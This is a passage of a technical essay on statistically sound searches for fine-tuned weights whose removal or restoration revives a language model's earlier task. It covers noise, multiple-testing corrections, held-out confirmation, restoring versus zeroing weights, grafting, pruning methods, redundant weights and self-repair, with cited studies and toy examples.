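where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores on one example and *n* is the number of examples. (The standard error is the standard deviation of an average over repeated samples.) The variance of the difference equals Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*), so the more the models agree on which examples are hard, the less noise there is. A model with one weight removed agrees with the original almost everywhere. If the intact model gets half its answers right and the altered one answers a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, seven times as large. The best useless weight would then seem to gain 11 points.

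*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a scan on the same examples does not reveal data noise, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same question will produce identical results every time. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second is not reliably better, even if neither ever changes an answer.

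The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence more than tripled the standard error. Earlier-task examples that reuse a few strings or templates need the same adjustment.

### Less noise from the loss

The loss registers smaller effects than accuracy does, and it often has less noise. Miller compares grading one randomly sampled answer with using the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, using the probability reduces the variance by two thirds.

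*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports a similar benefit when comparing language models. It divides the spread of scores across models by the variation in scores across the last few saved versions of one model. Switching from the usual metric to the loss per byte of text raised this ratio from 21 to 65 on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, but only from 24 to 29 on SQuAD, a reading test. The noise in that comparison comes from training, so the result is only indirect evidence about a scan.

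A few examples can still dominate an average loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's weight for "import" and "from", for example, hardly mattered elsewhere. If a weight has the same effect on one token in 1,000 and none on the others, its average effect reaches five standard errors only when the sample contains about 25 of those tokens, which requires a sample of about 25,000 tokens.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

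A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed. Researchers often accept a result if its *p*-value is below 0.05, but if they tested 3 million weights that have no effect on the behaviour, about 150,000 would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made no correction for the number of regions tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some measurements of the model's internals correlated with whether a film review was positive (*p* < 0.05), although the model had learned nothing.

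The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates. For 3 million weights, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000000017, which corresponds to 5.5 standard deviations, or 1.7 points in the worked example. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict when many weights have real effects. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/3,000,000, and accepts the first *k* weights. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted weights are false discoveries. If only one weight stands out, both methods set the same threshold for it.

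Bonferroni is too strict when effects are correlated. A permutation test takes the correlations into account:

1. During the scan, store each weight's change in loss on each example.
2. Give every example a random sign, plus or minus, and multiply all the weights' changes on that example by it.
3. Average the changes again and record the largest improvement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.

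The real best improvement should exceed at least 95% of the recorded ones. The test assumes that a useless weight is equally likely to help or harm by a given amount on any example. It needs about 12 gigabytes of storage for 3 million weights and 1,000 examples, but no further runs of the model.

Corrections for multiple testing are not yet routine. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop such methods for screening thousands of neurons. Correction is also needed when far fewer items are compared. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models, a third of the differences between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction.

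Passing a corrected test shows only that an effect is unlikely to be zero. With enough examples, even a gain of 0.01 points would pass, so a revival must also reach the target loss.

### Choosing on one half, confirming on the other

Splitting the examples avoids most of these calculations. The researcher runs the whole search, including any rescoring, on one half and then tests the chosen removal once on the other half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, the test involves one candidate instead of 3 million.

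With 500 examples in each half, the standard deviation in the worked example is 0.45 points. Among the weights with no real effect, the highest scorer will seem to gain about 2.2 points on the first half. On the second half, its expected gain is zero, and it has about a 1 in 40 chance of gaining 0.9 points or more. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of a real effect, which the first half tends to exaggerate because a helpful weight is more likely to rank first when noise has raised its score.

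The researcher loses this protection by continuing to test new candidates on the second half until one succeeds. They can test ten candidates there if they correct the threshold for ten tests.

Selection can inflate a gain even when there are few options. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of building circuits from gradient scores, chose between them on validation data, and then reported results on separate test data. On one measure of circuit quality, the chosen method beat the standard one by an average of 7% on the validation data and 2% on the test data, across six pairings of a model and a task. On the test data, the gain was smaller in all six pairings, and in two of them the chosen method did worse than the standard one.

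### Noise in gradient scores

A gradient-times-weight score can be noisy even when the weight does nothing on average. Suppose that 3 million useless weights each score +3 on half of all possible examples and −3 on the other half. Over a sample of 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of each weight's average score is 3/√1,000 ≈ 0.095, and the largest of the 3 million averages is about 0.47. A wrapper weight that scores 0.4 on every example would rank below it. With 4,000 examples, the largest useless score falls to about 0.24 and the wrapper weight ranks first.

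Pruning studies that needed only a few samples are therefore a poor guide to how many samples a revival search needs. With ten samples, the noise in this case would be ten times as large as with 1,000.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such scores vary between inputs. For each input, they measured the exact effect of altering a connection, or edge, between components of the language model GPT-2 small, and also estimated that effect from the gradient. The exact effects had a standard deviation of about half their mean, while the standard deviation of the gradient estimates often exceeded their mean. In those cases, an average of gradient estimates would need at least four times as many inputs as an average of exact effects to reach the same relative precision.

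If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. Sampling noise is a problem for edges whose average is close to zero or to the average of a competing edge.

The sign of a gradient score is a particular concern in a revival search. Nikankin and colleagues computed gradient scores on ten samples of data and found that some edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. This happened for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on one task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on another. To filter out unreliable edges, they used bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay clearly on one side of zero.

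But their formula makes the interval too narrow. They divide the standard deviation across bootstrap datasets by the square root of the number of datasets, although that standard deviation is already the standard error. With ten datasets, the interval is about a third of the proper width, so some unstable edges will pass. A revival search can use the same idea without the division.

### How stable the selections are

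Molchanov and colleagues tested the stability of their 2019 scans by measuring filter importance on both training and test images. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 95.67%, and switching to the test images did not change which pruning scores did best. This is good evidence that a scan of whole filters is repeatable, but weaker evidence that its top few filters would stay the same. The scans used squared changes in the loss, so they could not test whether the signs were repeatable. Single weights usually have smaller effects, which noise can hide more easily.

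Results from circuit research are less reassuring. Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and searched for a circuit in each, using a form of integrated gradients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of ten edges each that share seven edges have an overlap of 0.54. Overlap averaged 0.561 and ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on matching verbs to nouns.

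Newly generated datasets gave a higher average overlap, 0.79. New data should vary at least as much as resampled data if the datasets are the same size, so the bootstrap figure may exaggerate the instability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits from three runs on different subsets of the data.

Some of the instability comes from how the gradients are combined. Integrated gradients give equal weight to every step between two inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each step by how much the component's output changes in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 examples for each task. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more.

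More examples of the same format may not help if the model handles other formats differently. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate circuits for two groups of sentence templates, even though all the templates tested verb agreement. The paraphrases Méloux and colleagues tried had a much smaller effect, with an average overlap of 0.80. Including some new formats in the confirmation half is still sensible.

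Smaller units seem to be less stable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes five searches, each with a different random seed, for circuits in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences. Of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 83% appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 36% of neurons. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits for individual inputs reused most of the same large components but far fewer of the same neurons. Single weights may be even less stable than neurons.

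A selection can change a lot with little effect on the error rate. When Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they got circuits with an overlap of only 0.086 but error rates of 20% and 19%. Several different sets can apparently work about equally well, in which case more data would not single out one of them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. The equivalent in a search for a single weight is to report how often the same weight ranks first. This requires no new runs if the scan has stored each example's result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which repeats the search after deleting random parts of the data, keeps only components that appear often enough, and leaves borderline ones undecided.

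### Differences between training runs

Sampling noise is the uncertainty that comes from testing one fine-tuned model on a limited number of examples. Fine-tuning again with the training examples in a different order would produce another model, which might have its wrapper in other weights or have no wrapper. Testing the first model on more examples can't show how often either would happen.

More training runs also cannot replace test examples. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image networks with human brain activity, using five training seeds for each learning method. For one brain region, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.002. The uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger. The difference between two of the methods could have been anywhere from −0.014 to 0.004, so consistent results across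 seeds were not enough to show which method scored higher.

Training can also cause differences too large to be sampling noise. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark, but fewer on another.

A held-out test can therefore support the claim that a particular weight hides the earlier task in a particular model, but showing that a kind of fine-tuning usually creates removable wrappers requires several fine-tuning runs. Repeating the search on the last few checkpoints from one run takes less compute and can serve as a first check. *Signal and Noise* found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between such checkpoints also varied more between models with different starting weights or data orders, though nobody has shown that this holds for wrappers.

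The runs should be compared by how many weights must be removed for a revival and how much accuracy returns. Weight positions are a poor basis for comparison because separately pretrained models can arrange equivalent neurons in any order. Even models fine-tuned from the same starting point may differ, as Jain and colleagues' compiled models apparently did at different learning rates.

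## Setting a weight to zero or back to its earlier value

Removing a weight means replacing it with another number, and the choice of number can affect the outcome of a search. Zero is the usual choice because it requires only the fine-tuned model. The main alternative is the value the weight had before fine-tuning, which requires a copy of the pretrained model.

A fine-tuned weight is *w* = *w*₀ + Δ, where *w*₀ is its earlier value and Δ is the weight change. Zeroing the weight removes both parts, while restoring it removes only Δ. The difference hardly matters for *v* in the toy network or for most weights in the compiled models of Jain and colleagues, because these weights started at or near zero. But if fine-tuning moved a weight from 3 to 4, zeroing it also removes the original 3, which the earlier task may need.

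A scan that restores weights takes as long as one that zeroes them, but it measures only the effects of changes made by fine-tuning. A weight that fine-tuning did not change always scores zero. Restoring every weight recreates the pretrained model and so completely recovers performance on the earlier task. The remaining question is how few weights need to be restored to achieve this.

### Gradient times weight change

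The gradient score for restoring a weight comes from the same Taylor expansion as before. The weight now moves by −Δ instead of −*w*, so the loss changes by about

−*g*Δ + *h*Δ²/2.

The first-order estimate of the improvement is *g*Δ, the gradient times the weight change. A neuron's score is the sum of *g*Δ over its row.

This score is usually more accurate than *gw* because the step is shorter. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) report that weights in their language models typically change by around 1% of their earlier size. For a change of that size, the first-order term is about 100 times smaller than for zeroing, but the neglected curvature term is about 10,000 times smaller.

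The two scores can rank weights differently. Suppose the earlier task is to count the a's in a string and add three, and a network outputs *w*₁*x* + *w*₂, where *x* is the number of a's. Pretraining set the weights to 1 and 3, and fine-tuning moved them to 1.02 and 4. For a string with five a's, the right answer is 8, but the network outputs 9.1, so half the squared error is 0.605.

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ |
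|---|---|---|
| Value before fine-tuning | 1 | 3 |
| Value after fine-tuning | 1.02 | 4 |
| Gradient *g* | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Score for zeroing, *gw* | 5.61 | 4.4 |
| Measured improvement from zeroing | −7.395 | −3.6 |
| Score for restoring, *g*Δ | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Measured improvement from restoring | 0.105 | 0.6 |

Gradient times weight ranks *w*₁ first, while gradient times weight change ranks *w*₂ first by a factor of ten. The bigger problem with zeroing is that zeroing either weight raises the loss, so even someone who zeroed every weight in turn would conclude that no single weight was suppressing the earlier task. Restoring *w*₂ to its earlier value cuts the loss from 0.605 to 0.005.

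The gradient must come from the fine-tuned model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead expands the loss around the pretrained weights, and notes that the first-order term is close to zero there for tasks the pretrained model already does well. In the example, the pretrained network makes no error, so its gradient is zero and both weights would score zero.

### Replacing a neuron's output with its average

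Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and overwrite a neuron's output while the model runs. Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value to use here, because it isn't necessarily neutral for the model. If a neuron's output always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, setting it to zero lowers the value passed to later layers by about 10. Setting it to 10 removes only the variation.

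The main attraction of mean replacement, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), is that it deletes the information that varies across a set of inputs and keeps what is constant. For a wrapper, this can be exactly the wrong approach. The toy network's wrapper adds 1 to every answer, so replacing its contribution with the average, which is also 1, changes nothing. Using the average from the pretrained model, where the contribution was zero, would remove it.

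*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a different replacement value, the constant that gives the lowest loss. This method would also remove this wrapper. But a constant fitted to the earlier task could cancel the wrapper from an unrelated neuron, by making that neuron subtract 1. Performance on the earlier task would then recover, and the search would identify the wrong neuron.

How much the replacement value matters depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, the mean and a value taken from a different input. When only the circuit was replaced, the three agreed to within seven percentage points on how often this broke the model's prediction. When everything outside the circuit was replaced, the circuit still reproduced the prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with values from other inputs. Zero was the most lenient choice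 in that test, but *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found it harsher, because more components had to stay in place to maintain performance. Since neither zero nor the mean is reliably the stricter choice, a claim that a circuit is sufficient means little unless the replacement value is given.

The average weight is close to zero, so the choice that matters when replacing weights is between zero and their earlier value. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) overwrote 75% or all of the weights in selected matrices of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. Using each matrix's overall average instead of zero made almost no difference to how much the model's predictions changed. Using the averages of single rows or columns gave a similar ranking of the damage but made the generated text more variable.

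### Grafting: copying the change into the pretrained model

Grafting adds fine-tuning changes to the pretrained model, whereas restoring weights undoes them in the fine-tuned model. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) gave a small set of weights their fine-tuned values, left all the others at their pretrained values, and measured how well the resulting model did the fine-tuned task.

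To choose the set, they started with the weights that had moved furthest in fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection over 100 optimisation steps to lower the loss on the fine-tuned task, which makes it a form of learned mask. The adjustment was necessary because the furthest-moving weights alone did much worse when the set was small, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

The grafting experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model of the BERT family, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. With the larger training sets, fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On tasks with one input sentence, average accuracy was 91.3% for the grafted models and 92% for the fully fine-tuned ones. On tasks that compare two sentences, the averages were 80.9% and 84.3%, respectively. Random sets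 of weights of the same size did far worse.

When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model could not do the task even if it kept 90% of its weights. The 8,500 weights are therefore sufficient only when added to an intact pretrained model, which is the sense of sufficiency that suits a wrapper.

A successful graft doesn't show that the grafted weights are necessary for the fine-tuned task. To test that, a researcher would set the same 8,500 weights in the fine-tuned model back to their earlier values and see whether the model fails at the task. The graft also doesn't show that these weights suppress an earlier task. To test that, the researcher would run the grafted model on the earlier task. If it still does well, the damage came from changes outside the graft, and restoring the grafted weights would be the wrong repair.

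Whether a small graft exists also depends on the training algorithm. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With AdamW, a more common choice for language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small graft that worked well for a model trained on a single task, probably because AdamW rescales each weight's steps so that weights with tiny gradients move about as far as the rest. They did find small grafts when they added a penalty on the total size of the weight changes. The same task can therefore be concentrated in a few weights or spread over many, depending on a training setting that hardly affects accuracy.

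### Dropping most of the change at random

Some methods discard weight changes without measuring which ones matter. One of them, DARE, restores each weight to its pretrained value with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − *p*) so that their expected total stays the same. The aim is to save storage, since the fine-tuned model can then be stored as a short list of differences from the pretrained one.

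Random dropping works if many small changes add up to the effect. Suppose 1,000 changes each raise a neuron's output by 0.001, for a total of 1. Keeping a random 10% and multiplying them by ten gives 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Keeping 1% and multiplying by 100 raises the standard deviation to 0.31. But if one weight provides the whole effect, a random 10% misses it nine times out of ten. So if the model can still do the fine-tuned task after random dropping, that is evidence against a wrapper made of a few weights.

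Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, examined where the method fails. They proved an upper bound on the error in each neuron's output. The bound rises with the multiplier and with the average and variance of the changes, each weighted by its input. A multiplier smaller than 1/(1 − *p*) reduces the noise but no longer keeps the average correct. The table gives BERT's scores after they dropped 99% of the changes, for judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2).

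| Method | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 56.24 | 90.25 |
| DARE, with a multiplier of 100 | 4.25 | 51.00 |
| Smaller multiplier, tuned on labelled examples | 48.96 | 85.64 |
| Smaller multiplier, tuned on unlabelled text | 45.20 | 85.81 |
| Penalty on large changes in fine-tuning, then DARE | 57.24 | 88.17 |

With a better multiplier, a random 1% of the changes, about a million weights, kept most of the fine-tuned performance. Another random 1% would share almost none of those weights and should do about as well, so no particular million is necessary. This is compatible with the grafts of 8,500 weights, because one very small set of weights and many larger sets can each produce the same behaviour. A researcher therefore can't conclude much from the size of a working set without also trying random sets of that size.

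Deng and colleagues found that choosing changes by importance worked better than choosing them at random when the changes were large and the fine-tuning could not be altered. These are also the conditions under which a few weights are most likely to matter individually.

### Forgetting-aware pruning

On Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, Huang and colleagues restored the 90% of weights that had changed least to their pretrained values. Performance on the fine-tuned tasks hardly fell, but general abilities often stayed badly damaged, so the largest 10% of the changes were enough to cause that damage. After fine-tuning on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, the average score on four general tests was 0.129, against 0.620 for the pretrained model.

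Their alternative gives each change the score

*S* = |Δ| − *m*|Δ|/|*w*₀|,

where *m* is the average size of the pretrained weights in the same matrix. It restores the 90% of weights with the lowest scores. The first term favours large changes, which the new task is likely to need, and the second penalises changes that are large relative to the weight's earlier value. In their worked example, *m* is 2.3. A change of 1.1 to a weight of −1 scores −1.4, and a change of 1.3 to a weight of −4 scores 0.6.

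The formula simplifies to |Δ|(1 − *m*/|*w*₀|), which is positive only if the weight was larger than average before fine-tuning. In effect, the method keeps large changes to large weights and undoes nearly all others. It uses no examples or gradients, so it does not measure whether a change helps or harms the earlier task.

On WikiQA, it raised the general score from 0.129 to 0.629 at the same rate of restoration, and the task score was 0.964 in both cases. Across eight fine-tuning tasks, Llama3-8B had an average task score of 0.814, compared with 0.816 before pruning. Its general score was 0.6112, compared with 0.6132 for the pretrained model. Restoring about 7 billion weights revived the model's general ability, but it did not narrow the search to the few weights responsible for the fine-tuned behaviour.

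Later tests were less favourable. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, which used two smaller models, the method repaired 86.9% of the damage to other benchmarks but kept only 77.8% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned task. It also wiped out the gains that fine-tuning had brought on other benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B scored 84.4% after fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, but pruning lowered this to 51.8%. That was almost exactly its score before fine-tuning, so the method had undone the training in that case. *HyperRepair* tested the method on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which stores the weight change as a product of two small matrices. It was the best of the existing methods on Qwen2.5-7B, but not on Llama-3.1-8B. Its general score on Qwen2.5-7B was 57.0, against 61.2 for the paper's new method. A fixed rate of 90% evidently suits some models much better than others.

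### Filtering patterns instead of weights

*Spectral Unforgetting* proposes selecting patterns in the weight change instead of individual entries. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern combines one set of input strengths with one set of output strengths, and its singular value measures how strong it is overall. The method, DG-Hard, works on one matrix at a time:

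1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the weight change.
2. Decompose the change into patterns.
3. Discard every pattern whose singular value is below a threshold. For a square matrix, this is about 2.86 times the median singular value.
4. Add the remaining patterns back to the pretrained matrix.

The threshold comes from random matrix theory. If the change were pure noise, its singular values would all fall below a predictable limit, so any well above it probably reflect something the model learned. The method needs no examples, and the largest run took under three minutes on one GPU.

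The tests covered two models, seven fine-tuning tasks and nine other benchmarks, for 126 combinations. Fine-tuning lowered the benchmark score by at least three percentage points in 30 of them and raised it by at least three in 55. On average, DG-Hard closed 80.9% of the gap where scores had fallen, kept 73.1% of the gain where they had risen, and retained 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks. Moving every weight halfway back to its earlier value gave 76.3%, 55.8% and 97.5% on the same three measures.

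The halfway method matters for localisation because it repairs about three quarters of the damage without selecting any weights, and it barely reduces performance on the fine-tuned task.

One comparison also weakens the paper's explanation that the damage lies in weak, noise-like patterns. Each method shrank the weight change to half its overall size. On Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on Winogrande, the DG-Hard filter had the best balance of repair and preserved gains. But on the two damaged benchmarks, moving every weight halfway back to its earlier value did better than DG-Hard, at 91.1% against 90.3% in mathematics and 81.7% against 75.3% in science. Keeping only the largest individual changes did better still. Shrinking the change in almost any way repaired the damage, and the filter's main advantage was in preserving the gains. The filter would also fail if the damage lay in a strong pattern,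 as it may in the models of Palit and colleagues, where a shift in one common direction hid the old facts.

A few patterns can involve many weights. In one Llama-3.2-3B matrix with 25 million entries, the filter DG-Hard kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. Viewed entry by entry, both the full change and the part the filter discarded looked like uniform speckle, so a search over single weights would find nothing in that matrix.

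Coarser localisation may still be possible. In the Qwen model, filtering only the MLP matrices brought the mathematics score to 89.2%, about as high as when filtering everything, while filtering only the attention matrices left it at 58.5%. In Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on medical questions, where the damage was mild, the choice of matrices made little difference.

### When the change is spread over many weights

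Suppose the toy network's wrapper is spread over 10,000 weights, each multiplying an input of 1. Before fine-tuning, half were 0.02 and half were −0.02, so they cancelled out. Fine-tuning raised each by 0.0001, which adds 1 to every answer, so half the squared error is 0.5.

Restoring one weight lowers the loss by 0.0001, which sampling noise could easily hide. Restoring 50 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.495. Restoring any 5,000, or moving all 10,000 halfway back, removes 75% of the loss. All the weights have the same *g*Δ, so none ranks above another.

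Zeroing gives a very different impression. The positive weights are now 0.0201, and gradient times weight ranks them above all the others. Zeroing any 50 of them lowers every answer by 1.005 and takes the loss almost to zero. This restores the earlier task by removing 0.5% of the weights, but those weights contained only 0.5% of what fine-tuning added, so the removal has offset the wrapper and left nearly all of it in place.

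If zeroing a set of 50 weights revives the earlier task but restoring the same weights to their pretrained values does not, the set compensates for the fine-tuned change but does not contain it. Jain and colleagues zeroed 5 to 15 neurons in their trained models, and that result alone cannot rule out compensation. When the pretrained model is available, restoring the chosen weights takes one more evaluation.

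## Weights that matter only in combination

When a wrapper is spread over many weights, each of them still has a small effect. If the weights are redundant, removing any one of them may change nothing at all. Suppose fine-tuning has turned a network that counted the a's in a string into one that outputs

*x* + min(1, *v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *x* is the number of a's and *v*₁ and *v*₂ both equal 1. The two weights sum to 2, but the network never adds more than 1.

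| Weights removed | Output for five a's | Half the squared error on the earlier task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.5 |
| *v*₁ | 6 | 0.5 |
| *v*₂ | 6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

An exhaustive scan gives both weights a score of zero, the same as an idle weight. Their gradients and curvatures are also zero, because a small change to either weight leaves the sum above 1. Greedy repetition stops immediately because the added 1 disappears only when both weights are removed, so no single removal lowers the loss.

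*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two rocks hit a bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some effect of its own, and the exact zeros in the example are a worst case.

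Inserting weights instead of removing them can reveal redundant ones. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ were zero before fine-tuning, setting either one to 1 in the pretrained network makes it add 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such combinations as logic gates. The wrapper above is an OR gate because either weight is enough, whereas it would be an AND gate if it used *v*₁ × *v*₂, which needs both. Chen and colleagues show that removal finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and that insertion does the reverse. When they used removal, gradient estimates found none of the inputs to OR gates, while greedy search and learned masks found some.

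Their analysis covers the outputs of components, but the same logic applies to weights. A researcher who has a copy of the pretrained model can test each weight both by removing it from the fine-tuned model and by inserting its fine-tuned value into the pretrained one, which takes twice the computation. The researcher can then remove all the weights found by insertion together.

Integrated gradients can also detect the pair if they start from the pretrained weights. As *v*₁ and *v*₂ increase together from 0 to 1, their sum stays below 1 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is nonzero. Each weight scores 0.25, and the two scores add up to the full improvement of 0.5. The follow-up test has to remove both weights together, because removing each one separately would show zero effect and wrongly rule out both.

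### Weights that help alone but do harm together

Two removals that each help alone can cancel out, as in the earlier example with the learned numbers 1, 1 and −1. With more weights, the result can be far worse than removing nothing. Suppose the wrapper consists of ten weights of 1 and a constant of −9, so the network still adds 1. Removing any one of the ten weights gives the right answer, so all ten tie for the best score. Removing *k* of them leaves an error of 1 − *k*, and the loss, half the squared error, is (1 − *k*)²/2. That is 0 for one weight, 0.5 for two, 2 for three and 40.5 for all ten. Removing the ten top-scoring weights therefore makes the loss 81 times as large as in the intact network, where it is 0.5.

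The Taylor expansion for removing a set *S* explains the failure. The loss changes by about

−∑ *g*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + ½ ∑ ∑ *w*ᵢ*H*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ,

where the sums run over the weights in *S* and *H*ᵢⱼ is the Hessian entry for weights *i* and *j*. In the example, every *g*, *w* and *H* equals 1, so removing all ten changes the loss by −10 + 50 = 40. Single scores, even with the curvature correction, leave out the off-diagonal entries and predict a fall of 5. The missing 45 comes from the 45 pairs among the ten weights.

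The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *K*, the number of weights removed, so the risk rises quickly. A simple precaution is to test the model after removing the top weight, then the top two, and so on up to *K*. This takes only *K* runs and would have shown where to stop in this case.

### Why nobody tests every pair

Testing the removal of every pair of weights would find *v*₁ and *v*₂, but a real model has far too many pairs to test. The table uses the same speeds as before.

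| Candidates | Number of pairs | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,400 rows | 54 million | 63 days |
| 3 million weights | 4.5 trillion | 14,000 years |
| 7 billion weights | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 780 billion years |

Testing every pair of rows in the small transformer would take 63 machines a day, while testing every triple would take one machine about 600 years. A shortlist of 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairs, which take 14 hours to test, but a shortlist based on each weight's individual score would leave out *v*₁ and *v*₂.

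Another option is to estimate the pair effects instead of measuring them. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) looked for the set of weights whose joint removal would raise the loss least, in order to compress networks. Their method starts with a set of small weights and repeatedly swaps a weight in the set for one outside it whenever the estimated gain is large enough. It estimates this gain from the Hessian, taking into account all the other weights in the set.

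Yu and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy, without adjusting the remaining weights. Accuracy fell to 66.6% when they selected the weights jointly and to 34.6% when they scored each weight separately. The two methods did equally well when they removed only half the weights. Joint selection also made little difference in MobileNet, a larger image network.

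A revival search could use the same swapping procedure if it kept the gradient term, which Yu and colleagues and *Optimal Brain Damage* both drop. It would still miss *v*₁ and *v*₂, because the Hessian is zero in a flat region.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models have a form of redundancy called self-repair, in which later components partly make up for a removed one. Researchers detect it using the logit of the correct next word, which is the model's raw score for that word before it calculates probabilities. They measure how much a component directly adds to the logit, then remove the component and measure how far the logit falls. If it falls by less than the direct contribution, the rest of the model has compensated.

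McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect best predicted this compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

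Repair on this scale would make a wrapper harder to find, but not impossible. If the rest of the network restored 70% of a wrapper weight's effect, a scan would measure only the remaining 30% and would need about 11 times as many examples to detect the weight equally well.

Compensation is also irregular. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a head that supported the right word made the model more confident in that word. An improvement after a removal therefore doesn't prove that the removed component was harmful. Up to about 30% of the compensation came from the final normalisation layer, which scales up the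 remaining signal when a removal makes the total smaller.

Some components seem to have almost no effect until another one is removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying "Mary". In the intact model, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

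Gong and colleagues then tested whether different scores could find the eight backups. They measured the chance that a score ranks a random backup above a random other head; guessing would give 50%. Removing one head at a time gave 60%, and the best gradient score from the intact model gave 67%. Their own method, which removes the three main heads first and then measures how much the effect of each remaining head grows, gave 94%.

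They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same output, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based on this information from the intact model can tell the two apart. Their method needs only two extra runs per candidate instead of a test of every pair, but the researcher must already know the main components. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%.

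For a revival search, this suggests removing a promising weight and rescanning the others, even if removing that weight alone achieved little. The usual greedy rule would stop too early. But if neither of two redundant weights looks promising, as in the *v*₁ and *v*₂ example, the search has no obvious starting point.

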